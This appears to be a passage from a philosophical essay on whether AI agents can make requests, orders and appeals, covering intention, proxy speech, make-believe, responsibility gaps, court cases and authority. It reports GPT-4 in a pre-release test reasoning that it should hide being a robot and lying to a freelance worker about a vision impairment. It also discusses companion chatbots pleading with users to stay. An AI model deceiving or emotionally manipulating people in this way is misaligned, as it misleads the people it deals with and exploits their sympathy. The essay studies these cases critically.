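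The test can show that a program is not pursuing the goal it first seemed to pursue. Researchers trained a program to play the video game CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the far right. It ran right and got the coin, so it seemed to be trying to get the coin. When they put the coin directly in front of it, it kept running to the end of the level. A program trained with coins in many places changed course to get them.

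Ward and colleagues tried the test on GPT-4. A user wrote that he thought he was having a heart attack and asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, it advised him to chew the aspirin unless he was allergic. This change in advice meant that, by the behavioural definition, GPT-4 had intended to get him to seek help.

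In another trial, they gave GPT-4 the goal of making the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit until the user said the word. It did not stop when the user said "apple". When they told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first tried to get the user to say "monkey".

A third trial gave a less clear result. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, this means that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. Naming it may instead have shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless. In either case, the added sentence did more than guarantee that the user would know how to make C-4.

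This difficulty affects the other trials too. A sentence about an ambulance changes the text the model continues, and a good imitation of a doctor would also change its advice. Frankish could say that GPT-4 was playing the chat game well both times. A case in which messages read well but fail to get results would test his view against his opponents'. Suppose the worker always answers "Of course!" and never turns up. An agent that aims to get the shop open should start writing to someone else, but an agent that aims only at good conversation has no reason to switch.

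If the worker has already promised to come at nine, the roster program still sends its evening message, so by this test it does not intend her to come. An agent that reads her promise and therefore doesn't write to her passes the test. But a programmer could make the roster program pass by adding a line that cancels the message after a promise, and a thermostat passes too, because it stops heating a room that is already warm. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the behavioural definition can attribute intentions to a very broad range of systems. They consider it more appropriate the more closely a system fits the model of a rational agent, so it matters how many different changes the agent can cope with.

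### Looking for plans inside the network

A deep theorist wants evidence beyond behavioural tests, of a state inside the model that represents the outcome and helps to produce the action. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported something of this kind in 2025. They examined a Claude model as it completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Activity corresponding to the word "rabbit" appeared before the model began the second line, and the model then wrote a line ending in that word. When the researchers suppressed this activity, the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit".

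This is good evidence that a model which produces one word at a time can sometimes look further ahead than the next word. A representation of the end of the line shaped the words that led to it, as a plan would. But a plan to end a line with "rabbit" is a plan about text, and the chat game allows for such plans, since a good player would also think ahead about rhymes. To support the claim that the shop agent makes a request, researchers would have to find a state that represents the worker opening the shop and that shapes the message in the same way.

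They would also need a reason to call that state an intention. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* discusses the parallel problem for beliefs. An internal state counts as a belief only if it is accurate where we would expect the system to have true beliefs, fits with the system's other beliefs, occurs across different domains, and typically helps produce the system's behaviour. Finding a pattern of activity in a single task cannot establish all of this. An intention would presumably have to meet similar conditions. For example, the state should persist when a worker refuses and disappear once the shop is open. Researchers can check this only by watching what the agent does, so a deep theorist needs behavioural tests as well.

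### GPT-4 and the freelance worker

Testers ran the CAPTCHA test before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and it soon became the standard example of a machine getting a person to do something by lying. They prompted the model to write out its reasoning, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

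The historian Yuval Noah Harari took the incident to show that GPT-4 had the equivalent of a theory of mind. Tiehen is unpersuaded and cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who argued that GPT-4 showed less agency than press reports suggested. People had given it the task and prompted it along the way, so the incident does not show that a model would, on its own, think of hiring somebody or care about getting past a CAPTCHA.

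GPT-4 may still have had an intention in writing to the worker, since people carry out tasks that others set them and still intend each step. Its written reasoning is stronger evidence of intention, because it links the false answer to what the worker would otherwise find out. But models can write reasoning that does not reflect how they arrived at an answer, and a single exchange does not show how GPT-4 would have behaved in other circumstances. Ward and colleagues' method suggests a test in which the testers tell GPT-4 that the worker is happy to help robots. If GPT-4 then stopped claiming to be visually impaired, that would be some evidence that it had lied to keep the worker from refusing.

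The request and the lie also need separate treatment. The request could work only if the worker understood that somebody wanted the puzzle solved, so there could be a communicative intention behind it. The lie depended on his not seeing through it, so the aim of deceiving him was not communicative, for the same reason as Luna's omission from the advertisements.

### Whose intention would it be?

If something intended the worker to open the shop, we still have to say what it was. The network itself is an odd candidate, because the same parameters may be running a shop in one city and helping a student with homework in another. The network would then have to want the shop open and also have nothing to do with shops. Frankish raises this problem in a footnote. He assumes that he is talking about a physical copy of the model, but thinks there may be a case for a separate agent in each chat session.

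In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers favours something closer to the session. He argues that we talk to "quasi-agents", virtual entities tied to a conversation thread and its memory, rather than to an abstract model or a piece of hardware. They have quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, meaning that we can interpret their behaviour as if they believed and wanted things. Calling them "quasi" leaves open whether they are real beliefs and desires. On Dennett's theory, they are real if the interpretation predicts enough of the behaviour, while a deep theorist would need to know more before deciding.

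A third possibility is that the intentions belong to the character the model plays. Murray Shanahan and others have described chatbots as playing roles, such as that of a helpful assistant. If a model plays a shop manager, perhaps the manager wants the shop open but the model doesn't, just as Hamlet wants revenge but the actor playing him doesn't. The manager's request would then be fictional. Mallory takes a view of this kind, on which what chatbots write has meaning only within a game of make-believe.

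Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, argue that it is plausible to regard the characters people talk to in chats with language models as real and as having beliefs, desires and intentions. The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that the lasting companion people seem to meet in a chat is an illusion. A data centre in Vancouver may process one step of the conversation, one in Virginia the next and one in Texas the one after, connected only by the written record. Keeling and Street reply that the character exists in the conversation, where the user and the model each form expectations about the other, so it can survive a change of computer.

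Their argument relies on Dennett's theory, which they do not try to prove. They claim that predicting such a conversation efficiently requires attributing mental states to the character. This distinguishes the character from Wilson, the volleyball that a castaway befriends in the film *Cast Away*, because we can predict what the ball will do without attributing opinions to it.

Keeling and Street also consider two friends playing Dungeons & Dragons, one as a ruthless queen and the other as a servile bard. We can predict some of the game from what the queen wants, but they deny that she has a mind because the players' minds explain the game more simply and reliably. The same reasoning could be used to deny that the character in a chat has a mind, if the model had a mind that explained the chat better. On Frankish's view, the model does have a mind of sorts, with many beliefs and a desire to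 play the chat game. Keeling and Street can then attribute a mind to the character only if its aims predict things that the model's aims do not.

The comparison with fiction is less convincing for an agent with tools. Hamlet's revenge takes place only in the play, but if the "shop manager" schedules a worker for nine o'clock, the real roster changes. Even if being the manager is a role, a human manager has a role in the same sense.

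Birch's objection is also weaker against requests than against companionship. People who think they have a companion suppose that someone is there from one day to the next. A request needs an aim that lasts long enough to produce the message and, ideally, to deal with the answer. If the worker replies that she is ill, the agent's software adds her reply to the text containing the roster and the original message. The model continues from there, possibly on another computer, and may then write to a colleague. Another copy of the network, working on a student's homework, does none of this. The thread is therefore the most plausible bearer of an intention about this worker and this shop, at least on a shallow theory.

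## Who is speaking when a language model asks?

Even if the agent in the shop intends nothing, its message may still be somebody's request. When a secretary phones a worker and reads out the manager's instructions, the manager is making the request, even if the secretary doesn't care whether the shop opens. Philosophers have explored several positions between "the model asks" and "nobody asks", and perhaps the most influential is that the model speaks for someone else.

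### Sending a child to buy flour

*Artificial Speech and Its Authors* (Nickel 2013) calls this proxy speech. In its example, Bart sends his eight-year-old daughter Lisa to buy a bag of whole wheat flour. He doesn't know the exact price or which brands the shop has, so he leaves those details to her. Lisa must be able to talk to the shopkeeper and adapt to what is on the shelf, but she needn't be a competent speaker in general. If someone later asks why they bought whole wheat flour, Bart is the one who should answer.

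Nickel divides the authorship of a machine's message in a similar way. The machine supplies the content and wording. The person or company that deploys it supplies the force that makes the message a request or a promise, and is responsible for it. Nickel was writing about much simpler systems than today's, but even those produced messages that no engineer had thought of. For example, Google Maps could give directions from Amsterdam to Irkutsk that perhaps no one had considered.

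In the shop, the owner is in Bart's position and the agent is in Lisa's. The owner wants the shop to run and lets the agent decide whom to write to. "Please open the shop at nine tomorrow" is then the owner's request, even if the owner never learns of it, just as Bart may end up buying a brand he has never heard of.

But Lisa can also ask for things herself. She wants the flour, at least during the errand, and she knows the shopkeeper will fetch it because she asks. If Bart sent a dog with a note in its basket, the note would still be his request, but he would have chosen the words. The agent chooses its own words, as Lisa does, but it may mean nothing by them, just as the dog means nothing by the note. Nickel's example therefore doesn't show that one party can give the force of a request to words chosen by something that intends nothing.

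A case from the philosopher Herman Cappelen, which Mallory quotes, comes closer to showing this. Someone finds writing on the ground and uses it to ask people for a quarter. The writing turns out to be an accidental ink spill. Cappelen thinks it would be preposterous to say that the finder never asked for a quarter. So people can make requests with words that nobody meant when they first appeared. If the owner reads the agent's message and forwards it to the worker, the owner has asked her to come.

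An owner who never sees the message might adopt it in advance by telling the staff to treat whatever the agent writes as coming from the owner. This would be like signing a blank cheque, which commits the signer to whatever sum someone else fills in.

### When there is nobody to speak for

Williams and Bayne object that a typical exchange with a chatbot has nobody in Bart's role. Someone recorded the announcement "Please mind the gap", and when Siri reads out a text from your brother, your brother is telling you something. But a general-purpose chatbot composes its replies without direct human involvement. Suppose a student asks for help with an essay, and the chatbot answers, "Could you paste in the question?" The company that made the chatbot has no particular wish to see the question and doesn't know the student exists. Williams and Bayne accept that there is a clearer principal when an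 organisation endorses in advance whatever its system writes, as the police department does in Green and Michel's example of the traffic robot. However, such cases are only a small part of what people use chatbots for.

They also discuss an objection from Butlin and Viebahn that applies even when there is a principal. A proxy who reads from a script is a conduit, and the principal does the asserting. A proxy who is free to interpret the principal's position, such as a press officer, makes their own assertions about what the principal believes. If chatbots are conduits, the theory leaves out the flexibility that made them look like speakers. If they are more like press officers, they need the understanding and attitudes that the theory was supposed to make unnecessary.

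The objection seems weaker for requests than for assertions. Suppose a collector sends an agent to an auction and tells him to use his judgement. When the agent bids 5,000 pounds, he makes the collector's bid, because the collector authorised him to, even though he isn't reporting what the collector believes. Auction websites let people leave bidding to software, and the bids are still theirs. In the same way, a language model's request might belong to whoever authorised the model to make it. A follower of Grice would answer that bidding, like christening, depends on special conventions, whereas people can ask for things without any.

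### The roster, the agent and the companion

Proxy speech fits the roster program well, because the owner approved its message in advance. If a fault sends the message to a former employee, the owner can say that nobody meant to ask her, and she will probably accept this.

When an agent has a broad task, such as running the shop at a profit, it matters whether a message falls within that task. The owner would normally stand by a request to open at nine. But suppose the agent asks the worker to post a glowing review of the shop under a false name, which the owner never wanted. Then either the owner has made a request against their own wishes, or the owner has asked for nothing and any request is the agent's.

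For many purposes, lawyers hold the principal responsible in such cases. In *The Phantom Agent*, a study of how law should treat AI systems that seem to act on purpose, Gervais and Nay explain that someone who gives an agent a broad mandate bears the risk of how the agent uses it. An instruction such as "negotiate the best available terms" therefore increases the principal's risk. Gervais and Nay also ran 100 simulated negotiations over software licences between two AI agents, which had general aims but no templates or tactics. The agents invented budget ceilings and cost constraints that were not in their instructions. A company that used such an agent could end up telling a supplier "we can't go above this figure" although nobody at the company had set a figure.

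The legal rule determines who is liable for such messages, and that is not always whoever is asking. Once the owner has told her to forget about the fake review, the worker knows the owner doesn't want it. She may still have a claim against the owner if she has already posted it and got into trouble.

Proxy speech can explain some pleas. "Please come in, there is nobody else" can be an appeal to sympathy for the owner, who may really have nobody else. Charity fundraisers also plead on behalf of others.

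The view that a model speaks for a principal works much less well for a companion chatbot that writes, "Please don't go, I'll be so lonely without you." The only principal it could be speaking for is the company. When an interpreter says "I", the word refers to the person they are interpreting for. If the chatbot speaks for the company as an interpreter would, then the company is saying that it will be lonely, which is absurd, and a user who stays out of pity doesn't pity the company.

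The company may still be responsible for the plea without being the one who pleads. Nickel imagines a coffee retailer that pays the engineers of a car navigation system to misstate the fastest route, so that drivers pass its shops. He calls the directions insincere because the designers deliberately made the system depart from its apparent purpose. A company that offers people companionship but trains its chatbot to keep them online as long as possible does something similar. That makes it responsible for the plea much as a playwright, who threatens nobody, is responsible for a villain's threats.

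### Playing at conversation

Mallory's view that chatbots' words have meaning only in a game of make-believe builds on the philosopher Kendall Walton's account of such games. An object becomes a prop when its features determine what the players are to imagine. If an actor playing Brutus stabs Caesar with a banana, the audience is to imagine a dagger, and the banana grower's intentions make no difference. Similarly, text on a screen can prompt a user to imagine that someone has asked a question, even if nobody has.

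Mallory applies this to ELIZA, a program that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum developed in the 1960s. Playing a psychotherapist called DOCTOR, it turned people's remarks into questions. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum considered this a sign of delusion. Mallory suggests she was no more deluded than a theatregoer who cries when a character dies. If she had believed DOCTOR was a person, she would presumably have worried about switching the computer off at night.

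Real action doesn't by itself refute this view. Children who pretend that the floor is lava really climb onto the sofa. Mallory also describes a customer who goes along with the fiction of talking to someone in order to buy a ticket, and who gets a real one.

People can also learn facts from a game. "Siri says that the film is on at 8pm" is literally false on Mallory's view, because Siri says nothing, but it still conveys when the film starts. A person can use that information outside the game to catch the film.

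It is less clear what one could take out of a game in which somebody makes a request, because a fictional request isn't information that might also be true outside the fiction. When a character on stage begs for help, the audience has no reason to climb up and help. The worker who gets the agent's message can conclude that the shop has nobody for the morning and that the owner will be annoyed if it stays shut. If she goes for these reasons, which are real, she is like the customer buying a ticket. But if she goes because she has been asked and thinks it would be rude not to, Mallory's view implies that she is acting on something that happened only in the game.

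A user who stays because a companion chatbot pleads with her might only be continuing a game of make-believe, much as someone reads another chapter of a novel because a character is in danger. One test is whether she still stays when it interferes with the rest of her life. Children stop pretending when dinner is ready. If she misses the last train home because the chatbot sounded so unhappy, it is harder to believe that she was only pretending someone needed her.

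Mallory grants that some people are not playing a game. People who argue with a bot on Twitter believing it is human are wrong, and so was the man who set out for New York to meet "Big sis Billie". The theory also explains little about a worker who thinks the manager wrote to her, because she isn't taking part in any game. It explains how informed users can talk to machines without being foolish, but the messages with the worst consequences may be the ones that people don't take as fiction.

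Williams and Bayne also object to Mallory's view that a modern chatbot is a more convincing prop than a pocket calculator but no closer to being a real speaker. They think there is a real difference, because a chatbot can do much of what speakers do and a calculator can't. Mallory's 2023 paper covers only the chatbots that existed then. It leaves open that later systems might have intentions or follow conventions, in which case their words would not be mere props.

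### What a proto-request would be

Proxy speech and make-believe are both unattractive accounts of how small children talk. A toddler who says "book!" isn't speaking on behalf of her parents or pretending to want a book. Williams and Bayne therefore take children as their model of a proto-asserter, a speaker with only some of the features of a full asserter.

A toddler who is asked what she did today may answer "zoo!" She seems to be telling you that she went to the zoo, but she may understand little of what the word means, and she may not think about what you believe. Children acquire the abilities behind assertion gradually and separately. Williams and Bayne don't claim that chatbots are just like toddlers, since chatbots can defend a claim, explain it and take it back, which toddlers do badly if at all.

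This also lets Williams and Bayne reinterpret the usual objections to chatbot speech, such as that chatbots lack beliefs or intentions. They think the evidence usually shows that chatbots partly have these features. For example, researchers have found patterns of activity inside some models that track whether a statement is true. When they altered this activity, the models treated false statements as true.

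They mainly discuss assertion, but the same approach can be extended to requests. The table gives rough estimates for some features of a full request.

| Feature | Toddler saying "book!" | Agent in the shop | Roster program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aims at getting the hearer to act | Clearly | On some theories | No, though the owner does |
| Adjusts to the hearer's answer | Yes, often by shouting | Yes | No |
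| Can say why it is asking | Barely | Yes | No |
| Treats refusal as permissible | Rarely | Usually, in its wording | No |
| Can owe the hearer something in return | Hardly | Doubtful | No, though the owner can |

The toddler and the agent differ most in the first row and in the rows on reasons and refusal. The toddler badly wants the book but has few of the manners of asking, while the agent has them and may want nothing. It would therefore be misleading to rank the two on a single scale of how close each comes to making a request.

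If a proto-request needs at least some aim concerning the hearer, the evidence Williams and Bayne offer for intentions in models is not quite enough. They cite "function vectors", internal states that represent a task such as translating from English to Spanish or finding the opposite of a word. Researchers can start or interrupt the task by intervening on these states, so the states seem to guide what the model does, as an intention would. But they concern what the model is to do with a text, whereas the aim behind a request concerns what somebody else is to do. An agent that writes to another worker when the first one refuses is better evidence, at least if one accepts a shallow theory of desire.

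On this test, the companion's plea could fall short of a proto-appeal even if the shop agent's message is a proto-request. The chatbot might aim to keep the user talking and might change its tactics when the user says goodbye, but an appeal also presents something as deserving sympathy. A toddler who cries "don't go!" is upset, which is why her cry moves her parents even though she can hardly explain her distress. If the chatbot has nothing even slightly like distress, its plea lacks a part of appealing that toddlers have from the start.

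### Who answers for the message

Löhr holds that speech acts create commitments between particular parties, and that some of these commitments fall on the hearer. Someone who receives a request normally has to comply or give a reason for not complying, whereas a legitimate order creates an obligation without further justification. When the agent makes a request of the worker, it is unclear to whom she owes an explanation if she refuses, or whom she can reproach if the request is outrageous.

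Löhr calls this a "speech act responsibility gap". The term comes from an older debate about harm caused by machines that learn, such as self-driving cars, whose behavior perhaps nobody could foresee or control. Anyone in a community can object to reckless driving, whereas a broken promise mainly concerns the person who received it.

To show that proxy speech cannot close the gap, Löhr imagines Alexa 2.0, a household assistant that keeps learning from its user for months after purchase. If the user orders chocolate and gets socks, Amazon owes the user an apology, because the user was buying from Amazon through Alexa. But suppose Alexa promises to buy a new product as soon as it comes out, then fails to. Amazon can check the program but may find nothing wrong with it, and it disclosed that the device makes mistakes while it learns. Löhr concludes that no human being or company has broken a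 promise to the user.

This leads to Löhr's dilemma. If chatbots cannot be responsible for what they say, they don't really speak, and Löhr thinks we would then have no language for describing what they do. The alternative, which he prefers, is to widen the notion of responsibility to cover them.

The dilemma is weaker than it looks, because we have ways to describe speech that falls short. We can say that Alexa produced the words of a promise, that it promised in make-believe, or that it made something like a child's promise. It is also unclear what widening the notion would achieve. The shop agent can already give its reasons, withdraw a request and write that it is sorry. Adults demand the same of small children, partly to teach them, before the children are fully responsible for anything. But if nothing is good or bad for the agent, as Butlin and Viebahn think of current chatbots, the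 worker gains little by reproaching it and does it no wrong by ignoring it. *The Testimony Gap* (2025) draws a different lesson, arguing that machines' lack of responsibility limits when their outputs can serve as reasons to believe something.

### An airline and its chatbot

Nickel foresaw that a company might try to exploit such a gap. He imagined an airline whose system sells tickets without taking a recent price rise into account. The airline then claims the sales don't bind it because they didn't reflect its intentions.

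A similar case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), reached a Canadian small-claims tribunal, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, about ten years later. Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died in November 2022. The chatbot on Air Canada's website told Moffatt that customers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the date on the ticket, even if they had already travelled. Moffatt booked flights between Vancouver and Toronto and applied within a week. The airline refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page stating this policy.

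Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because it amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It held that the chatbot was just a part of the website, that information from a chatbot was no different from information on a static page, and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

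The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so the false statement had to count as Air Canada's own. The tribunal decided that it did, although the airline had published the opposite elsewhere and probably nobody there had meant to make the false statement. This weakens the objection that a message has no principal unless somebody meant that particular message. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a legal commentary, describes the decision as a small step beyond earlier law on people's liability for pre-programmed automated tools. In effect, the tribunal treated the chatbot much like the roster program.

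Löhr could accept the result, since Air Canada was selling its own tickets through a chatbot it controlled, as Amazon does in the chocolate example. The decision also has limited reach, because it does not bind other courts and it concerned information rather than a request. The airline gave the tribunal no details of how the chatbot worked, and it may not have been a language model.

### A companion in court

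*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is closer to the case of the pleading companion. A fourteen-year-old boy had formed an intense emotional relationship with a chatbot on the Character.AI platform and then died by suicide. According to the complaint, he had withdrawn from his offline relationships, and the chatbot failed to direct him to help when he expressed suicidal thoughts. The suit was for wrongful death, negligence and product liability.

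Gervais and Nay recount that the defendants argued that the chatbot was a neutral tool for users' creative expression and that its output was protected speech. In 2025 a federal court in Florida declined, at that early stage, to treat the output as protected speech and dismiss the case on that ground. In July it also denied a motion that could have led to an immediate appeal. The court could let the claims proceed without deciding whether they were true or whether the chatbot had a mind. Gervais and Nay warn against reading too much into the case, but stress that the court looked at how the company had designed the system and whether it could have foreseen that users would become dependent on the chatbot.

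If a chatbot's output is defended as speech, the question is whose speech it is. In *Free to Speak, Not to Listen* (Blog of the APA, 2026), the philosopher Étienne Brown considers three answers, including the chatbot and the company that trains it. The chatbot could have a right to free speech, but this is doubtful if rights require consciousness. The company could have one, since the US Supreme Court has held that social media platforms express themselves when they decide which posts to show. Brown thinks that training a chatbot to recommend professional help to suicidal users is at least as expressive. However, on the standard account, conduct is expressive only if someone intends it to convey a particular message that an audience would recognise, and a company that trains a model hardly has in mind each message the model will write. This requirement is close to the one Grice set for speakers.

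The third answer is that the relevant right belongs to users, who have an interest in receiving information and ideas. On this view, a government might need to justify restricting a chatbot's output even if nobody is speaking. So a court ruling that a companion chatbot's plea was protected would not show that the chatbot or the company had pleaded with anyone.

### Intent as a legal tool

Courts often have to decide what someone intended, and Gervais and Nay argue that they can do this for AI systems without first settling whether machines have minds. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man agreed in writing to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court held him to the sale because his words and conduct had reasonably seemed serious. American statutes also recognise contracts that software concludes without human review, and the decision to deploy the software supplies the necessary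 intent.

Gervais and Nay propose five factors for deciding when to treat a system's conduct as intentional:

- how much it does on its own initiative
- whether it keeps pursuing a goal when it meets obstacles
- whether its design leads people to rely on it
- how hard its behaviour is to explain
- how risky the setting is, for instance because children use it

To test the second factor, they had an AI agent set up a working server while they introduced faults such as missing software and file errors. In 50 trials the agent sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal. An AI coding tool, Claude Code, designed and ran the experiments and made the first assessment of the results with little human steering, so it would be good for people to repeat them.

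Only the first two factors bear on whether a system is trying to get somebody to do something. The other three concern the people around it and the difficulty of proving what happened. A court could therefore treat an AI companion's plea as intentional in a product liability case, and a philosopher could still be right to deny that anyone had pleaded. Gervais and Nay accept that even within the law, the same conduct might count as intentional in tort but not in criminal law.

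They also oppose making AI systems legally responsible in their own right, because nobody can meaningfully punish or shame such a system, and because people could use it to escape blame. This conflicts with Löhr's wish to extend responsibility to chatbots, though he is mostly concerned with what the parties to a conversation owe each other, while they are concerned with who pays for harm. Gervais and Nay compare their approach to the law on animals, which makes keepers liable whatever the animal intended. If a man's dog knocks a stranger over, he can apologise for not holding the lead and pay for the torn coat, but he didn't knock the stranger over himself. Similarly, an owner whose agent sends the worker an outrageous request may be answerable for it without having made the request.

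## Does a model's order or appeal give anyone a reason to act?

Whoever is responsible for the agent's message, the worker still has to decide whether to open the shop at nine. She needs to know whether the message gives her a normative reason, meaning a consideration that counts in favour of opening it. A motivating reason, by contrast, is a consideration that actually moves someone to act. In the Manitoba experiment, nearly half the participants kept renaming files because a small robot told them to. The robot's prods clearly motivated them, but that does not show that they had any good reason to continue.

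A robber who tells a cashier to hand over the money usually gets it. In *What Is the Problem with Authority*, Owens describes such an order as a request backed by a threat, and the threat gives the cashier an excellent reason to comply. But the robber has no right to the money, and a cashier who hides some of it does not wrong him. Similarly, a companion chatbot may be able to keep a user up until two in the morning without having any claim on her time.

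### Three ways to give someone a reason

Suppose a man is about to berate a colleague, and you remark that this would be bad for the department. Enoch, in *Reason-Giving and the Law*, calls this purely epistemic reason-giving, because you have only pointed out a reason the man already had. A grocer who raises the price of milk instead triggers a reason, in Enoch's terms. She gives her customers a new reason to buy less milk, but only because they already had a reason to save money.

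Requests seem to do something more. In Enoch's example, which also opens *Giving Practical Reasons*, he asks a colleague to read the draft of a mediocre paper on a topic that does not interest her. She had no reason to read it before he asked, but now she has one. Enoch calls this giving a reason robustly.

| Way of giving a reason | Enoch's example | In the shop | Does it take an intention to give a reason? |
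|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing one out | Remarking that a scene would be bad for the department | "Nobody else is free tomorrow morning" | No |
| Triggering one | Raising the price of milk | Posting hours that the staff have agreed to work | No |
| Giving one robustly | Asking a colleague to read a draft | "Please open at nine", from a manager who wants her to come because he asked | Yes |

Someone can point out a reason by accident, and the grocer doesn't have to think about her customers' reasons. So a language model can give reasons in both ways even if it intends nothing. If the agent writes that nobody else is free, and this is true, the worker has learned something that may be a reason to go.

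Robust reason-giving is different. On Enoch's account, someone who attempts it

- intends to give the hearer a reason to do something, and communicates this intention,
- intends the hearer to recognise it, and
- intends the hearer's reason to depend, in an appropriate way, on that recognition.

Enoch supports the last condition with a variation on his example. The colleague doesn't care about him or his requests, but she reads the draft because the head of department overheard him asking and she wants to keep the head happy. She has done what he asked, but his request has not fully succeeded, because he did not intend her to treat it merely as an incentive. A threat, by contrast, fully succeeds even if the hearer treats it merely as a warning. "If you don't do it, I will kill you" gives the hearer the same reason as a bystander's warning that a killer is coming, or as an instrument that detects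 the danger.

These conditions resemble Grice's, except that they concern giving the hearer a reason to act rather than getting the hearer to act. This difference helps explain Kissine's example of a boss who orders her secretary to type a letter but hopes he will ignore her. She intends him to have a reason to type it, because otherwise she couldn't blame him for refusing, even though she doesn't intend him to type it.

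Having these intentions is not enough to create a reason. Enoch borrows a case in which the young son of a brutal dictator "orders" you to do something. The boy has no authority, even under his father's rules, but if you refuse, his father will be angry enough to hurt innocent people. So you have a strong reason to obey, and the boy intended to give you one. But your reason is to protect those people, and his order only triggered it. He tried to give you a reason robustly and failed, because you had no general reason to do what he tells you.

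Requests between colleagues succeed because colleagues have a general reason, within limits, to do what they ask of each other. If Enoch asks his colleague to read the draft, she has a reason to read it. One explanation is that she already had a conditional reason, to read it if he asked. Another is that her having a reason consists in his asking. Some religious believers think of moral obligation in this way. They hold that to be obliged just is to be commanded by God, and that no earlier duty to obey God is needed. Enoch finds this far too hard to believe about his own requests, especially since they give people reasons only some of the time. He concludes that giving a reason robustly is a special kind of triggering of a conditional reason, and that the asker's intentions distinguish it from other kinds.

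The agent's message could therefore fail to give the worker a reason to act because the agent lacks the intentions. Even if researchers found all of them inside the model, the worker would also need a general reason to do what this agent asks of her, and the example of the dictator's son shows that such a reason doesn't follow from the intentions.

Some philosophers deny that requests have any special power to give reasons. On the epistemic account, a request gives a reason merely by providing information, such as that the asker would like some help. Himma (2024), in *The Nature of Authority*, doubts that human beings can create entirely new reasons and thinks it more plausible that requests trigger reasons people already have, since doing favours is generally good. On either view, the speaker's intentions matter less, and whether anybody benefits matters more. If the worker opens the shop,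 her colleagues, the owner and some customers may be better off, whether or not the agent can receive a favour.

### Orders and the end of deliberation

A request leaves the hearer free to weigh it against her other plans, while an order is supposed to settle the matter. In *Mandatos y razones jurídicas dotadas de autoridad*, the Spanish translation of a 1982 essay, the legal philosopher Hart (1997) takes this idea from Thomas Hobbes, who wrote that a person commands when he says "do this" and expects his will to be reason enough. Hart infers that a commander intends his will to replace the hearer's deliberation, not merely to be the strongest reason she considers. He calls such reasons peremptory, a term from Roman law for steps in a trial that cut off further argument. Commanders often add threats, but in Hart's view these are a fallback for hearers who insist on deliberating.

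The reasons are also independent of content. A manager can order a worker to open at nine, count the till and wear an apron. These actions have little in common, but he intends his saying so to be a reason for each of them. An ordinary reason depends on the action it supports. If someone closes a window because she is cold, the cold is not also a reason for her to count the till.

On this account, the agent commands the worker only if it intends its message to replace her deliberation, which is more than aiming to have the shop open. Suppose she replies, "I've thought it over, and nine does seem best." A manager who meant to give an order might tell her that he wasn't asking for her opinion, but an agent that aimed only to have the shop open would have no reason to object. So even good evidence that an agent pursues goals would not show that it gives orders in Hart's sense.

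Authority, however, depends less on the commander's mind. For Hart, a commander has authority in a group when its members generally accept his words as peremptory reasons, whatever the words are about. Members may do so because they think he decides well, grew up with the practice, or want to do what everyone else does. Hart adds that such reasons can exist without commands. Courts may treat a local custom or an earlier judgment as settling what people must do, although nobody issued it as a command. By the same reasoning, if a shop's staff treat the agent's roster as settling who works, the roster can function as an authority among them even if the agent never commands anything.

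This shows only that the agent can have authority in fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Obligation and Authority* (2003) distinguishes such effective authority from justified authority, which effective authorities claim to have or are generally thought to have. It also reports an objection to Hart's earlier view that obligations arise from social rules that people practise and enforce. The objection is that people regularly urge mugging victims to hand over their wallets, but the victims have no obligation to do so. A staff's habit of obeying an agent might likewise create no obligation.

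The same entry quotes Robert Paul Wolff's point that obeying someone means doing what he says because he says it. The baristas at the Stockholm café treated their agent as an adviser. By Wolff's standard, they would not have been obeying it even if they had considered its suggestion about the eggs and agreed with it.

### Following an agent because it plans better

Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". His answer, the service conception, is that authority has to serve the people under it. Himma (2006), in *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me Doesn't Give You a Right*, sets out the three claims behind it. An authority's directives purport to replace people's own judgement about what to do. They should be based on reasons that already apply to those people. And the authority is justified to the extent that people are more likely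 to act on the right reasons by following its directives than their own judgement.

An invented example shows how the claims fit together. Suppose the worker is right seven times in ten when she decides for herself which shifts she ought to take, considering her own needs, her colleagues' and the shop's. The agent, which has everyone's availability and last month's sales in its text, is right nine times in ten. If she follows the agent only when she agrees with it, she will still be right only seven times in ten. She benefits only if she lets the agent's decision replace hers. She also shouldn't weigh that decision as an extra reason alongside her colleague's exam and the expected delivery, because the agent has already taken these into account.

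Even when a directive replaces the worker's judgement, she may sometimes be justified in disobeying it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Raz thinks that binding directives exclude only some competing reasons, typically convenience and ordinary preference. The worker's wish to sleep in would no longer count, but a medical emergency still might. Other philosophers think that directives create only a presumption against acting on competing reasons, and that people can set this presumption aside under certain conditions. This view suits an agent that is usually right about shifts but sometimes loses access to the rota.

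Whether an agent passes the test does not depend on whether it has a mind. A well-designed scheduling program without a language model could pass, while a human manager who forgets who is on holiday could fail. An agent could also pass the test for decisions about shifts but fail it for decisions about cooking. Raz adds that in some matters, deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. Choosing one's friends is probably one of these, but scheduling shifts doesn't seem to be.

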